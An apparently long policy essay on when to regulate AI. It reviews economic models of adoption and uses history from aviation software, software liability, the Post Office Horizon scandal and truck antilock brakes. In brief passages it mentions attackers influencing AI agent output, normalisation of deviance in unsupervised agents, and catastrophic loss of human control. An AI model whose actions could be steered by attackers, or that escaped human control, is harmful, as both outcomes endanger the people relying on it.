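*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, working paper 2023, journal article 2024) models an economy in which every sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may cause a disaster. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage, and some of those sectors can't switch back. Society learns about this risk only by waiting. Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of one, whether or not anyone is using the technology.

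In their numerical example, the chance that a disaster lies ahead starts at 20%, and if there is one, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 quiet years, the chance that one is still to come has fallen to about 8%. A sector should switch when its gain for the year exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck, which is

The expected yearly loss from getting stuck is (chance that a disaster lies ahead) × (yearly rate at which it would arrive) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (loss if stuck).

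At the start, the first three terms are 0.2, 0.05 and 0.5, so the risk of getting stuck is 0.5% a year. The best policy is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and speed up adoption as the fear recedes. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly because they assume that damage grows along with the technology's capabilities. They discount the future at 4% a year. In the most exposed sectors, the loss from getting stuck at the outset is about 336 times a year's output with the slower-growing technology and about 2,050 times with the faster one. At 3.8% growth, damage centuries from now counts almost as much as damage today. The 60-year figure therefore depends heavily on the gap of 0.2 percentage points between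 the assumed growth and discount rates.

A more robust result is that firms adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. A uniform tax on use can slow adoption, but it can't stop a sector whose harms fall mostly on other people from adopting first. Acemoglu and Lensman show that regulators can improve on the free market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. This policy sets a requirement in advance where the stakes are highest and allows free use elsewhere.

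They acknowledge that early use in a few sectors might speed up learning, which their model rules out. The model also leaves out any choice about how people use the technology, and they say faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse. A reliability requirement is meant to do something similar, so the 40 years are not an estimate of how long a hospital with such a requirement should wait.

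### If knowledge comes from use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models the opposite case, in which people can discover that a technology is harmful only by using it, and wider use makes discovery more likely. The hospital group's two-year choice has the same structure. If the agent is flawed, rolling it out to half the wards has a 50% chance of exposing the flaw. The table compares this with a perfect test that takes a year and needs no rollout.

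| Source of knowledge | Can the group turn back? | Best rollout in year one | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Yes | All wards | 6 |
| Use | No | Half the wards | 1.5 |
| Perfect test | Yes | Makes no difference | 6 |
| Perfect test | No | None | 6 |

The second row shows why a gradual rollout can make sense. With half the wards using the agent, there is a 20% chance that the group discovers a flaw and cannot avoid a loss of 7.5 in the second year. There is an 80% chance that it discovers no flaw. In that case, the chance that one exists falls to 25%, and the group extends the agent to every ward for an expected gain of 3.75. The average is 0.8 × 3.75 − 0.2 × 7.5 = 1.5.

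If the group can reverse the rollout, deploying an agent may be worthwhile even when it will probably do more harm than good at first. With a 50% chance of a flaw, the group expects to lose 2.5 in the first year and gain 5 in the second. Gans concludes that learning from use generally favours faster adoption when adoption is reversible, while learning in a laboratory favours delay when adoption is irreversible.

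Both kinds of learning can apply to the same agent. Silent running, which measures only the agent's own errors, resembles testing in Gans's laboratory. Gans notes that such tests work less well when the effects of AI depend on how people respond to it. The agent's effects depend on this once pharmacists come to trust it. A regulator could therefore set the limit on the agent's own errors before the handover, but would have to revise the rules on supervision as evidence comes in.

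The model's weak point is its assumption that full use always exposes a flaw within one period. A rare disaster may not show up for decades. Gradual harms, such as pharmacists losing their skills, may also take longer than a year to appear, however many wards use the agent.

*Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) considers two competing designs whose harms are both unknown. People learn mainly about the design they use, so banning one also stops them from finding out whether it was dangerous. Gans finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards works better than early restrictions in many scenarios, because firms then take possible harm into account when they choose a design. This requires firms that can afford to pay and courts that can trace the harm, and both conditions are hard to meet after a catastrophe. Gans also acknowledges that one design can pull so far ahead that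 switching becomes very expensive, as happened with light-water nuclear reactors.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model limited trials in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. In the model, the chance of learning about an AI system's harms rises with the number of people in the trial, but less than proportionally, so smaller trials give a higher chance of learning per user. Under one version of their formula, a trial with 25% of the users needed to guarantee an answer has a 50% chance of producing one, and a trial with 1% of them has a 10% chance.

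In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and the regulator can't observe their beliefs. A tax on expected or actual harm fails because a developer who expects no harm expects to pay no tax. The best policy has two stages. The regulator first either permits release or requires a trial, and after a trial it either permits wider release or withdraws the system. Guerreiro and colleagues see Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026 as a real example of a limited trial.

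Their policy assumes that the regulator can withdraw the system after the trial, and that harm in the trial is, on average, a fair guide to later harm per user. Both assumptions may fail for high-stakes AI. For example, if pharmacists grow careless only after years of working with a good agent, a short trial will make the agent look safer than it is.

### A limit on speed

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for people to learn both as the technology scales up and as time passes at a given scale. In the hospital, processing more orders would reveal the agent's error rate sooner, but finding out whether pharmacists are forgetting how to check by hand would still take time.

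Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can reverse the scaling. They also assume that the firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it captures more of the gains or bears less of the harm. They recommend an adaptive speed limit. At each date, the regulator caps the technology at the level it would choose itself given the evidence so far. The firm can scale freely up to the cap and pays no tax.

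This works because the firm is less cautious than the regulator. If the firm chooses to stay below the cap, it has probably seen a warning sign that the regulator has missed, so the regulator should let it stay there. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or how much risk it likes. A regulator with good information about a firm might do better on average with a policy designed for that firm.

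They also prove that, when the technology has finitely many levels, the adaptive limit is the only policy that has this guarantee and that the regulator would never later want to replace. This matters because requirements announced years ahead help only if developers believe the regulator will keep to them.

A speed limit combines features of advance and scaling requirements. The regulator can announce before deployment that growth will depend on evidence, then set each cap as the evidence arrives. A hospital that must complete six error-free months before it doubles the agent's workload has a simple speed limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the caps should be, who should set them, and how to monitor and enforce them. Their model has a single firm, so it doesn't cover what happens when a rival elsewhere faces no limit.

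### When slowing down buys safety

Time may also help people make a technology safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) studies a frontier AI developer that divides its computing power among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. The regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe, meaning an irreversible loss of human control over AI, below a ceiling. It also promises to delay progress by no more than a year, so that a rival can't overtake. It makes both promises before anyone knows how productive safety research will be.

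Gan takes his main figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed such ceilings. In this scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. The danger from the final model is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. This takes at least 17.2 months, even with all computing power devoted to safety. With a year's delay, the regulator has 30 months. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the regulator can't both meet the ceiling and keep the delay to a year.

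Gan also describes a policy that does work if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The developer spends a year on safety alone and then repeats its original development path. Computing power has quadrupled by then, so the same research takes a much smaller share of it and the rest can go to safety. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe falls to 8%. Customers receive nothing for the whole 30 months, so they lose 13% of the value of five years of service.

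Time has little value unless the developer uses it well. If safety research achieves nothing, one of the proposed rules for slowing development raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous models are around for longer. Early months are usually worth more than late ones, since what researchers learn early protects every later model. But if safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve, and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time for a year-long pause is after about nine months.

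These figures are judgments, and Gan cites other estimates of the risk from AI that range from 5% to 25%. He also assumes that the developer obeys the rule and that somebody can measure the monthly risk, which nobody yet knows how to do. His results still show how a requirement set in advance can become a premature constraint, since a regulator that fixes both a level of safety and a date may demand something that researchers can't deliver in time.

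### Do the costs of delay multiply?

One argument for early rules, which has some merit, is that the costs of delay multiply while the costs of early action only add up. Suppose a hospital group starts with an AI agent on 10 wards and doubles the number of wards every year. If correcting a bad agent costs a fixed amount per ward, waiting five years raises the bill 32-fold. The number of connections between programs can grow even faster. Ten programs that all exchange data with one another have 45 links, and twenty have 190.

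But growth of this kind stops when the group runs out of wards. The cost per ward may not be fixed either, since a developer can send a software update to 320 wards for little more than it costs to send it to 10. The cost of rehiring and retraining pharmacists, however, rises with every post the group has cut.

The losses from acting early can also grow. Suppose a useful agent would bring benefits of 1, 2, 4 and 8 in its first four years, and 16 a year from then on. A rule that delays it by a year loses 16 in total, rather than just the first year's benefit of 1, because every later benefit also arrives a year late. An early rule can also discourage future inventions. Gans cites a study by Galasso and Luo, who found that medical implant patenting fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability.

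The economic models can't settle the matter because they assume multiplied effects from the start. Gan assumes that safety knowledge reduces every later danger by the same proportion, so early research has a multiplied effect. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage grows as the technology improves, but so does the output that society gives up by waiting.

Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for intervening can weaken over time when harm spreads from one system to another. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders does the most good before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The analogy fits some AI failures better than others. If many hospitals use agents built on the same model, one flaw can affect all of them at once, but unlike with a virus, the developer may be able to repair them all at once.

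Waiting to restrict AI has not always proved harmful either. In 2023 prominent figures called for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Koh and Sanguanmoo, who favour speed limits, think the call now looks premature, because people have learned a great deal from more powerful systems and those systems have not caused significant harm. A good outcome so far is weak evidence about rare disasters, but it counts against the idea that every year of delay makes matters much worse.

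The claim is most plausible when use is growing fast, when people and other systems are reorganising around the technology, and when no central update can undo the damage. A hospital could test this by returning to manual checking for one day each year and recording the cost. If that cost rises much faster than the number of orders, the hospital is becoming locked in, and a rule that protects its ability to return to manual checking is more urgent.

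## The argument from lock-in, tested on the history of software

The economic models do not settle whether a bad technology or a bad rule is harder to undo in practice. The history of software offers some evidence, because aviation authorities imposed strict requirements on it early on, while companies that sold ordinary business programs faced almost none for decades.

The argument from lock-in has four premises:

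1. Defaults and habits harden, so changing them becomes steadily more expensive.
2. They harden before the evidence of harm is complete.
3. An early requirement can shape them.
4. An early requirement that turns out to be wrong is easier to correct than a bad default.

Someone who rejects any of these has a reason to wait.

### What makes a default harden

In 1985 the economist Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard to explain how an early choice can persist after the reasons for it are gone. Typists learned the layout because offices had those machines, and offices bought the machines because typists knew the layout. In 1989 the economist W. Brian Arthur published a general model based on increasing returns, meaning that a product becomes more valuable to each new buyer as more people use it.

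Suppose hospitals take turns choosing between two medication agents, A and B. Half of them would get 4 more units of value from A, and the other half 4 more from B. Each earlier buyer of a design adds 1 to its value, because users share software, training and advice. Once A is five buyers ahead, even a hospital that would otherwise prefer B does better with A, and so does every hospital after it. If the two kinds of hospital arrive at random, one design gets five ahead after 25 purchases on average, and there is a 99% chance that this happens within the first hundred. If a fault takes two hundred hospitals' experience to uncover, the market will almost certainly have settled on one design by then, because of the order in which hospitals arrived rather than the design's reliability.

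Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis re-examined the keyboard evidence in 1990 and found it weak. The best-known trial in favour of the rival Dvorak layout was a poorly controlled US Navy study, and a government study in 1956 found that retraining typists was not worth the cost. They also argued that when a much better product exists, somebody can usually make money by organising the switch, such as by offering discounts to early buyers. In later work they accepted that early choices often persist. They counted this as a market failure only if people knew of a better option at the time and it was worth the cost of switching, and they thought convincing examples were rare.

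This reply is stronger for keyboards than for reliability. A typist who switches keyboards benefits by typing faster, but a patient harmed by an AI agent had no say in buying it, so a supplier can't easily profit by selling that patient a safer one. Liebowitz and Margolis still set a fair test for anyone who claims that a bad default has become locked in.

Lock-in has causes other than increasing returns. Other programs come to depend on the quirks of an installed system, so even a repair can break them. Staff build their skills around the system. People drafting contracts tend to copy earlier ones, and a clause that makes the buyer bear all losses removes much of the supplier's reason to look for errors.

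Habits can become hard to change even without a contract or a market. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the 1986 Challenger disaster. The space shuttle's booster rockets had rubber seals in their joints that hot gas was never supposed to reach. From the second shuttle flight in 1981, engineers found damage to some seals, and each safe return made that amount of damage look acceptable. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed and seven astronauts died. Vaughan found that most of the people involved had followed procedure while their idea of an acceptable risk gradually shifted. NASA's written rules required critical parts to have a backup, but its managers formally waived the requirement for this joint.

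The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in December 2025. According to the software developer Simon Willison, Rehberger argued that companies treat a model's output as reliable even though it varies from run to run and an attacker can sometimes influence it. Suppose a team lets an agent act without human approval, and one action in 10,000 does serious damage. There is about a 90% chance that the agent's first 1,000 actions will do no serious damage, and the team may then decide that the next safeguard is unnecessary too.

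Rehberger describes a pattern without measuring how common it is. So does Luu's *Normalization of deviance* (2015), which uses anecdotes from his career to argue that software companies come to see poor practice as normal. The mechanism is plausible, but we can't infer from it how quickly a hospital would stop checking its agent.

### Automatic landing

British engineers began work on automatic landing at the end of the Second World War, hoping to let aircraft land in fog. According to Mentour Pilot's *Blind Faith*, by November 1945 a research unit had fitted test aircraft with radio altimeters and connected their autopilots to radio beams that marked the path to the runway.

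Before airlines could use automatic landing systems, Britain's Air Registration Board set a target of no more than about one fatal accident in ten million landings with them. Pilots landing by hand had a fatal accident roughly once in a million landings, so the board wanted automatic landing to be about ten times safer. In June 1965 a Trident airliner made the first automatic touchdown with fare-paying passengers.

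Confirming the target by trial would have taken 30 million landings without a fatal accident, by the rule of three, so the engineers had to choose a design whose safety they could calculate from the failure rates of its parts. The Trident had three autopilot channels, and two could outvote a faulty third. If each channel had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing during a landing (an invented figure) and failures were independent, two or more would fail together in about 3 landings in 100 million, which meets the target. A single channel would miss it by a factor of a thousand if every failure were fatal.

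The target therefore influenced the design before airlines had bought the equipment, trained crews on it and built timetables around it. This is the best case for an early requirement in the history of software and its forerunners, but the requirement was early only in relation to passenger service, since the board had some fifteen years of research to draw on. Authorities also kept the safety target fixed while letting airlines use the system in worse visibility step by step.

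### One in a billion

European regulators explain in their guidance to aircraft makers how they arrived at the limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Serious accidents had happened about once in a million hours, and aircraft systems had caused about a tenth of them. To do no worse, all the systems on a new aircraft together could cause one catastrophe in ten million hours. The regulators then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically:

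10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

Engineers could use service records to estimate how often a pump or relay would fail. They had no such method for software, which doesn't wear out and which nobody can test for long enough to prove the low failure rate required. In 1982 RTCA, a US body through which manufacturers, airlines and regulators write technical standards, published DO-178, a process standard for software. A developer who follows DO-178 has to meet a list of objectives for planning, writing, reviewing and testing the software, but doesn't have to give a failure rate. The list gets longer as the consequences of failure get worse. Regulators accept this as one way to satisfy the law.

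The first edition had three grades, and the current edition, DO-178C (2011), has five. The failure limits in the table come from the aircraft safety rules and apply to the whole system that contains the software.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Limit for the whole system, per flight hour | Objectives for the software | Of these, objectives that need an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
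| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | 26 | 2 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 | 0 |

Levels A and C differ by only nine objectives, but testing at level A is much more thorough. Take a program that should deploy reverse thrust only if the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever. At level C, testers must run every line of code, and one test with both conditions true can do that. At level B, they must also test a case where the decision is false, such as in the air with the lever untouched. Both tests would pass even if the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and". At level A, testers must show that each condition can change the result by itself. That requires a test with the lever pulled in the air, which exposes the mistake. A decision with ten conditions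 needs at least 11 such tests, compared with 1,024 to try every combination.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the methods as fairly elementary but slow and expensive. Consultants' estimates of the extra cost range from about a fifth to more than double, and manufacturers don't publish accounts that would show which estimates are right. Each change is also expensive because developers have to repeat part of the work. This gives manufacturers a reason to leave approved software alone, even when they could improve it.

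It is hard to tell how much this spending improves safety. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. They trace the accidents to flaws in the requirements themselves, as with the 737 MAX. This record would look much the same whether DO-178 works, aircraft makers would have done most of this anyway, or backup systems caught the remaining faults. No regulator allowed a similar fleet to fly without such controls, so we can't compare the two. Much of the fall in fatal crashes also came before 1982, as jet engines, navigation and training improved.

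Aircraft makers adopted software despite the strict requirement. In 1988 airlines began flying the Airbus A320, in which computers interpret the pilot's commands and move the control surfaces.

### Ordinary commercial software

In 1969 IBM announced that it would charge separately for much of its software, and a market in packaged programs grew over the following decade. US commercial law already allowed sellers to exclude the implied promise that goods are fit for their ordinary purpose. Software companies excluded it in licences that came with the product, often in a sealed box. Courts disagreed at first about whether buyers had accepted terms they could see only after paying, but from the mid-1990s courts increasingly enforced such terms.

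A builder called Mortenson used a program from Timberline Software to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. Because of a bug, the bid was about $1.95 million too low. Timberline already knew about the bug and had fixed it for some other customers. In 2000 the Washington Supreme Court still upheld a licence term that limited Timberline's liability to the price of the software.

Software companies also got used to repairing products after release. The internet made this cheap, and in 2003 Microsoft started issuing security patches on a fixed day each month. Patching weakens the argument from lock-in, because a company that can repair millions of copies overnight has less need to get everything right before release. Even habits inside a company can change. In 2002, after a series of damaging computer worms, Microsoft stopped most Windows development for about two months to train its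 programmers in security and review old code.

But a patch protects only the people who install it. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack disrupted at least 81 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. Some hospitals were running old versions of Windows, and others had not installed the patch. Updates can also spread a fault. In July 2024, in an incident Bloomfield and Rushby mention, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers.

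For games and word processors, the bargain was probably good. Most customers would rather have a cheap program with a few bugs than pay for level A testing, and the market might have been far smaller under aviation's rules. Problems arose when hospitals and other critical services came to rely on the same operating systems under much the same terms. High-stakes use had no clear start date, so regulators had no obvious moment to step in.

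The European Union's broadest response so far is the Cyber Resilience Act, which it adopted in October 2024. The act covers most connected hardware and software sold in the EU, with exemptions for products such as medical devices, cars and aircraft that have their own rules. Its duties start in stages:

- From 11 September 2026, manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product.
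- From 11 December 2027, they must sell products without known exploitable flaws and provide security updates, normally for at least five years.

Products already on the market by the later date are exempt from the design and update duties unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them. The act concerns security, so it doesn't cover arithmetic errors in a payroll program. A separate EU product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, makes software companies liable for certain harms to individuals and doesn't let them exclude that liability by contract.

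Lawmakers could therefore change the default, but it took them about forty years from the spread of packaged software. They also built on the industry's habit of fixing flaws after release. The Cyber Resilience Act makes patching, once voluntary, a legal requirement, whereas a rule written in 1980 might have required fewer flaws at release. Requiring patches may be the better rule, since regulators knew by 2024 that even careful companies ship flaws. It may also be the only rule that an industry built on patching could meet.

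### The presumption that computers are reliable

England had an early reliability requirement for computer evidence and then dropped it. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone who wanted to use a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer was working properly. In the 1990s the Law Commission, the government's adviser on law reform, recommended repeal. It thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls the commission's conclusions incorrect.

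Parliament passed the repeal in 1999, and it took effect in 2000. Courts then presumed under common law that a computer was operating correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). Repeal need not have led to this presumption. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that when Parliament repealed the equivalent rule for civil cases in 1995, no such presumption replaced it.

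At about the same time, the Post Office was introducing Horizon, a new accounting system. Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing from branches, and the Post Office blamed the subpostmasters who ran them. Mayer Brown reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015 based on Horizon evidence. In December 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon had been unreliable, and in May 2024 Parliament quashed the convictions by statute.

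It is uncertain how much of this was due to the presumption. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that, in principle, a defendant needs only a little contrary evidence to rebut it, after which the prosecution must prove that the computer record is sound. But the Post Office and its supplier held most of the evidence about Horizon's faults, so subpostmasters often had no way to get even that much.

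Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* gives a reason for caution. Its author, a journalist who has long covered the scandal, knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which anyone cited the presumption. The dates of the convictions are another reason. Mayer Brown counts 90 convictions in the 11 years before 1999, or about eight a year, against more than fifty a year afterwards. But it adds that the vast majority of those 90 came after Horizon was first used in 1996, while section 69 was still in force, so the old rule evidently did not protect those defendants.

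Section 69 relied on a weak method of proof. In a comment on the Post Office Scandal page, an academic who has worked as an expert witness since the early 1990s opposes simply reinstating the section. He recalls many exceptions and arguments about who was qualified to certify a computer, including a famous case where a store detective at Marks & Spencer supplied the certificate. A store detective could say that the tills seemed to be working, but not whether the software had a hidden fault. The requirement was easy to repeal because it inconvenienced prosecutors and did little to help defendants.

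The presumption has been much harder to remove. In a Lords debate on 11 February 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026), Baroness Kidron quoted two ministers, one Conservative and one Labour, who had resisted reform eight months apart in 2024. Both had said that courts now use computer evidence so widely that changing the rule would cause delays. She replied that this was a reason for reform, because the more courts depend on computer evidence, the more important it is to scrutinise it.

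The following month, peers proposed an amendment that would have abolished the presumption and made contested computer evidence admissible only if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that they withdrew it after the minister promised to deal with the problem through court rules. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, said in the debate that France, Germany and India all had stricter rules and that their criminal courts still functioned. He was relying on a summary in a letter from the minister, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that reform is more feasible than ministers had claimed.

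The promised rules are modest. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) show that members worried about the "potentially severe consequences" of having to establish in every case that a computer was working. They approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers. According to the committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026), the draft was meant to encourage compliance with conditions already in the law, so it would not have abolished the presumption. The committee's next amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), took effect on 5 October 2026 and did not change the hearsay rules, where the draft belonged.

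Courts are starting to face the same problem with AI. Westminster Brief reports that in the Lords debate of 10 March, one peer warned that presuming computer output is reliable is untenable when AI systems invent facts and people can fake recordings. In the United States, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules declined to recommend action on a proposed Rule 707, which would cover machine-generated evidence, and planned further study, according to its *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026).

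### How the premises fare

Defaults do become hard to change, but contracts and legal rules seem harder to change than code. Microsoft could rewrite Windows and change how its programmers worked within a few years, while liability disclaimers and the English presumption lasted for decades. The presumption also comes close to meeting Liebowitz and Margolis's demanding test. Parliament knew of an alternative, because it had already repealed the civil rule without creating a presumption, and the convictions suggest that a better rule would have been worth considerable delay in court. For hospitals, the terms of an agent's first contracts are therefore at least as important as its first version.

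Twenty years passed between the repeal of section 69 and the judgment against Horizon, so the default certainly became entrenched before the evidence was complete. But the evidence was slow to appear partly because of the default, since prosecutors did not have to examine Horizon unless a defendant first produced signs of a fault. A software company that bears none of its customers' losses likewise has little reason to count them. This strengthens the case for acting early, because existing rules may hide the evidence a regulator is waiting for. It also undermines a common assumption in the economic models, that people learn about harm automatically as time passes or use grows.

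How well an early requirement can shape behaviour depends on how people must prove they have met it and what happens if they fail. The target for automatic landing worked because an aircraft without a convincing safety analysis could not carry passengers in fog. Section 69 required proof from people who couldn't supply it. NASA had the right requirement for its booster joint, but its managers could waive it and keep flying.

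The evidence is mixed on whether early rules are easier to correct. Parliament repealed section 69 with a single clause, while the presumption that replaced it has survived one of the worst miscarriages of justice in modern English history. But the repeal was easy largely because prosecutors found the rule inconvenient and future defendants had no lobby. A rule that burdens well-organised people is easy to remove whether or not it is good. Lawmakers may also overcorrect when a clumsy early rule fails, as they did in England when they replaced a poor check with almost none.

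The history of DO-178, the aviation software standard, suggests that reliability requirements can become locked in too. RTCA has revised the standard three times but kept its basic approach each time. Manufacturers, toolmakers and consultants have invested heavily in it, and no regulator wants to be responsible for the first crash after relaxing it. If some of its most expensive tests add little safety, regulators and manufacturers may never find out.

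### Did aviation have it easier?

An obvious objection is that aviation's success won't carry over to AI. Automatic landing was one well-defined task. The runway, radio beam and aircraft changed slowly, and decades of landings by pilots supplied a baseline. The forum essay *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* bases a similar objection on specifications. Its author worked with engineers who built instruments for submarine-launched missiles and a solar probe, and they knew exactly what each part had to do and under what conditions. Nobody could write such a specification for an AI system that founds and runs companies, because its value would lie in doing things nobody had thought of.

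Bloomfield and Rushby see a similar difficulty in today's general-purpose models. The developer doesn't know where customers will use the model, so it can't work out the hazards, while the customer knows the setting but not how the model works. In aviation, the team responsible for an aircraft has to understand both.

One commenter on the essay replies that engineers could still aim for very high reliability on narrow tasks, such as 99.99% success at resisting a particular kind of attack. The author answers that this is like testing a car on a warm, dry indoor track before driving it fast in cold rain. But he also thinks rigorous engineering is the bare minimum for AI systems that could take power from people, since there would be no second attempt. So if his argument is right, the missing specification is a reason not to deploy such systems until someone can write one, rather than a reason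 to deploy them and add the requirements later.

Aviation software was also stable partly because of the requirements placed on it. Every change to approved software costs money, so manufacturers make fewer changes, and evidence about each version stays valid for longer. AI developers replace their models every few months partly because nothing makes them keep a model for longer. Regulators could slow this down, though that would delay new models, which are often better.

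Bloomfield and Rushby add that a developer can't make an everyday system highly reliable just by trying harder, because critical systems need different methods from the start. If so, a hospital that installs an ordinary agent and later needs aviation-like reliability may have to replace the agent, which would cost much more than patching it.

The medication agent falls somewhere between an autopilot and an AI that runs companies. It has a defined task, and a hospital can measure how well its pharmacists do the same work, although it would have to do so before cutting their jobs. Even if the hospital can't yet say what error rate it will accept, it can refuse in its first contract to presume that the agent is right. It can also require the supplier to keep complete logs, disclose known faults to every customer and give an injured patient's experts access to the system. Subpostmasters needed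 these protections long before anyone could have stated an acceptable failure rate for Horizon.

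## The argument from premature constraint, tested on early vehicle safety rules

The history of software has more examples of rules that came too late than too early, so road safety is a better place to look for premature rules. In the 1970s and 1980s, US regulators wrote two ambitious vehicle standards. One pushed truck makers to fit unreliable brakes, and the other contributed to the deaths of dozens of children.

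An early requirement can go wrong in at least four ways, which leave different evidence:

- It targets the wrong failure. Products pass the test but hurt people in ways the test doesn't measure.
- It demands technology that isn't ready. The regulator keeps postponing or loosening the rule, and products that worked at the factory break down in use.
- It freezes one design. Engineers abandon rival designs they had thought promising, while work on them continues in countries without the rule.
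- It favours large incumbents. Small firms pay more per product to comply, and some of them close or sell up.

A rule can do any of these things and still be worth having, so its critics also need to estimate what would have happened without it.

### Antilock brakes on heavy trucks

When a heavy truck brakes hard, its wheels can lock and slide, and the tractor may jackknife, folding up against its trailer. In 1970 the US road safety regulator, now called NHTSA, proposed FMVSS 121, a standard for vehicles with air brakes. A truck travelling at 60 miles an hour on a dry road would have to stop within 217 feet, stay inside a 12-foot lane and not lock any wheel for more than a moment.

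Most manufacturers told NHTSA that they could meet the standard only with antilock brakes, in which a small computer on each axle senses that a wheel is about to lock and briefly releases the brake. The standard set criteria for antilock brakes on vehicles that had them, but NHTSA maintained that the standard didn't require them. A truck maker and two trade associations challenged the standard in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. In *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the judges agreed that trucks needed antilock brakes in practice, regardless of the rule's wording.

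Many trucks also needed stronger front brakes to stop in the shorter distance. This made an antilock failure more dangerous, because strong front brakes without antilock could pull the truck to one side or make it jackknife. Older trucks took longer to stop, but they didn't depend on electronics to stay in their lane.

NHTSA repeatedly found that it had demanded too much. Between 1970 and 1976 it relaxed the required stopping distance from 217 to 293 feet and delayed the start date for trucks from January 1972 to March 1975. The equipment still broke down. The haulage company Consolidated Freightways checked some of its new trailers and found that 65% of the antilock devices were faulty. General Motors found 59% out of action in its own check, and Consolidated Freightways found a rate of 48% when it surveyed its trailers again in 1976. The Ninth Circuit acknowledged that these checks covered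 few vehicles, but all three found high failure rates.

Radio signals could make the antilock system malfunction, and the brakes then failed without warning. Some warning lights flashed all the time, so drivers disconnected them. The bus company Greyhound disconnected the antilock system on its new buses when they arrived.

NHTSA was slow to find out because it did little testing. It admitted in court that it had run no compliance tests in the year after the standard took effect. Its evidence of reliability included a trial of three tractor-trailers in the summer of 1975. Even if half of all trucks had a faulty system, a random sample of three would include no faulty ones one time in eight. NHTSA also relied on the lack of reported accidents caused by antilock, although manufacturers had warned that truck owners didn't always tell them about defects.

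In April 1978 the judges ruled that the standard had been "neither reasonable nor practicable at the time it was put into effect". They accepted that trucks needed better brakes and expected antilock to help once engineers had perfected it. But they struck down the 60-mile-an-hour stopping distances and barred NHTSA from enforcing a standard that required antilock until the agency had convincing evidence that the equipment was reliable on the road. *FMVSS Interpretation* (Levin, 1978), a letter from an NHTSA official to a trailer manufacturer, explained that the rest of the standard survived.

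There was also some evidence that the rules favored large firms. Small companies that turn a bare chassis into a dump truck or cement truck had to certify the finished vehicle. The regulations let them do this only with a road test, which NHTSA conceded they couldn't afford. The court ordered NHTSA to provide an alternative. The court cited no figures on how many of these companies had closed, so the bias is plausible but unmeasured.

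The main error was requiring technology that wasn't ready for mass production. Some trucks had easily met the required stopping distances, and antilock brakes already worked on some cars and aircraft. The serious trouble began when manufacturers combined thousands of new parts on ordinary trucks and sold them to ordinary fleets. One manufacturer had to introduce 40,000 new part numbers.

### Did the rule delay a working product?

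American manufacturers stopped developing antilock brakes for heavy vehicles after the ruling, according to NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995). One of them, A-C Sparkplug, went from making about 180,000 units a year to about 500 by 1984. NHTSA didn't require antilock on new tractors again until March 1997, 22 years after its first attempt. A critic could argue that the early rule damaged antilock's reputation and delayed its adoption by two decades.

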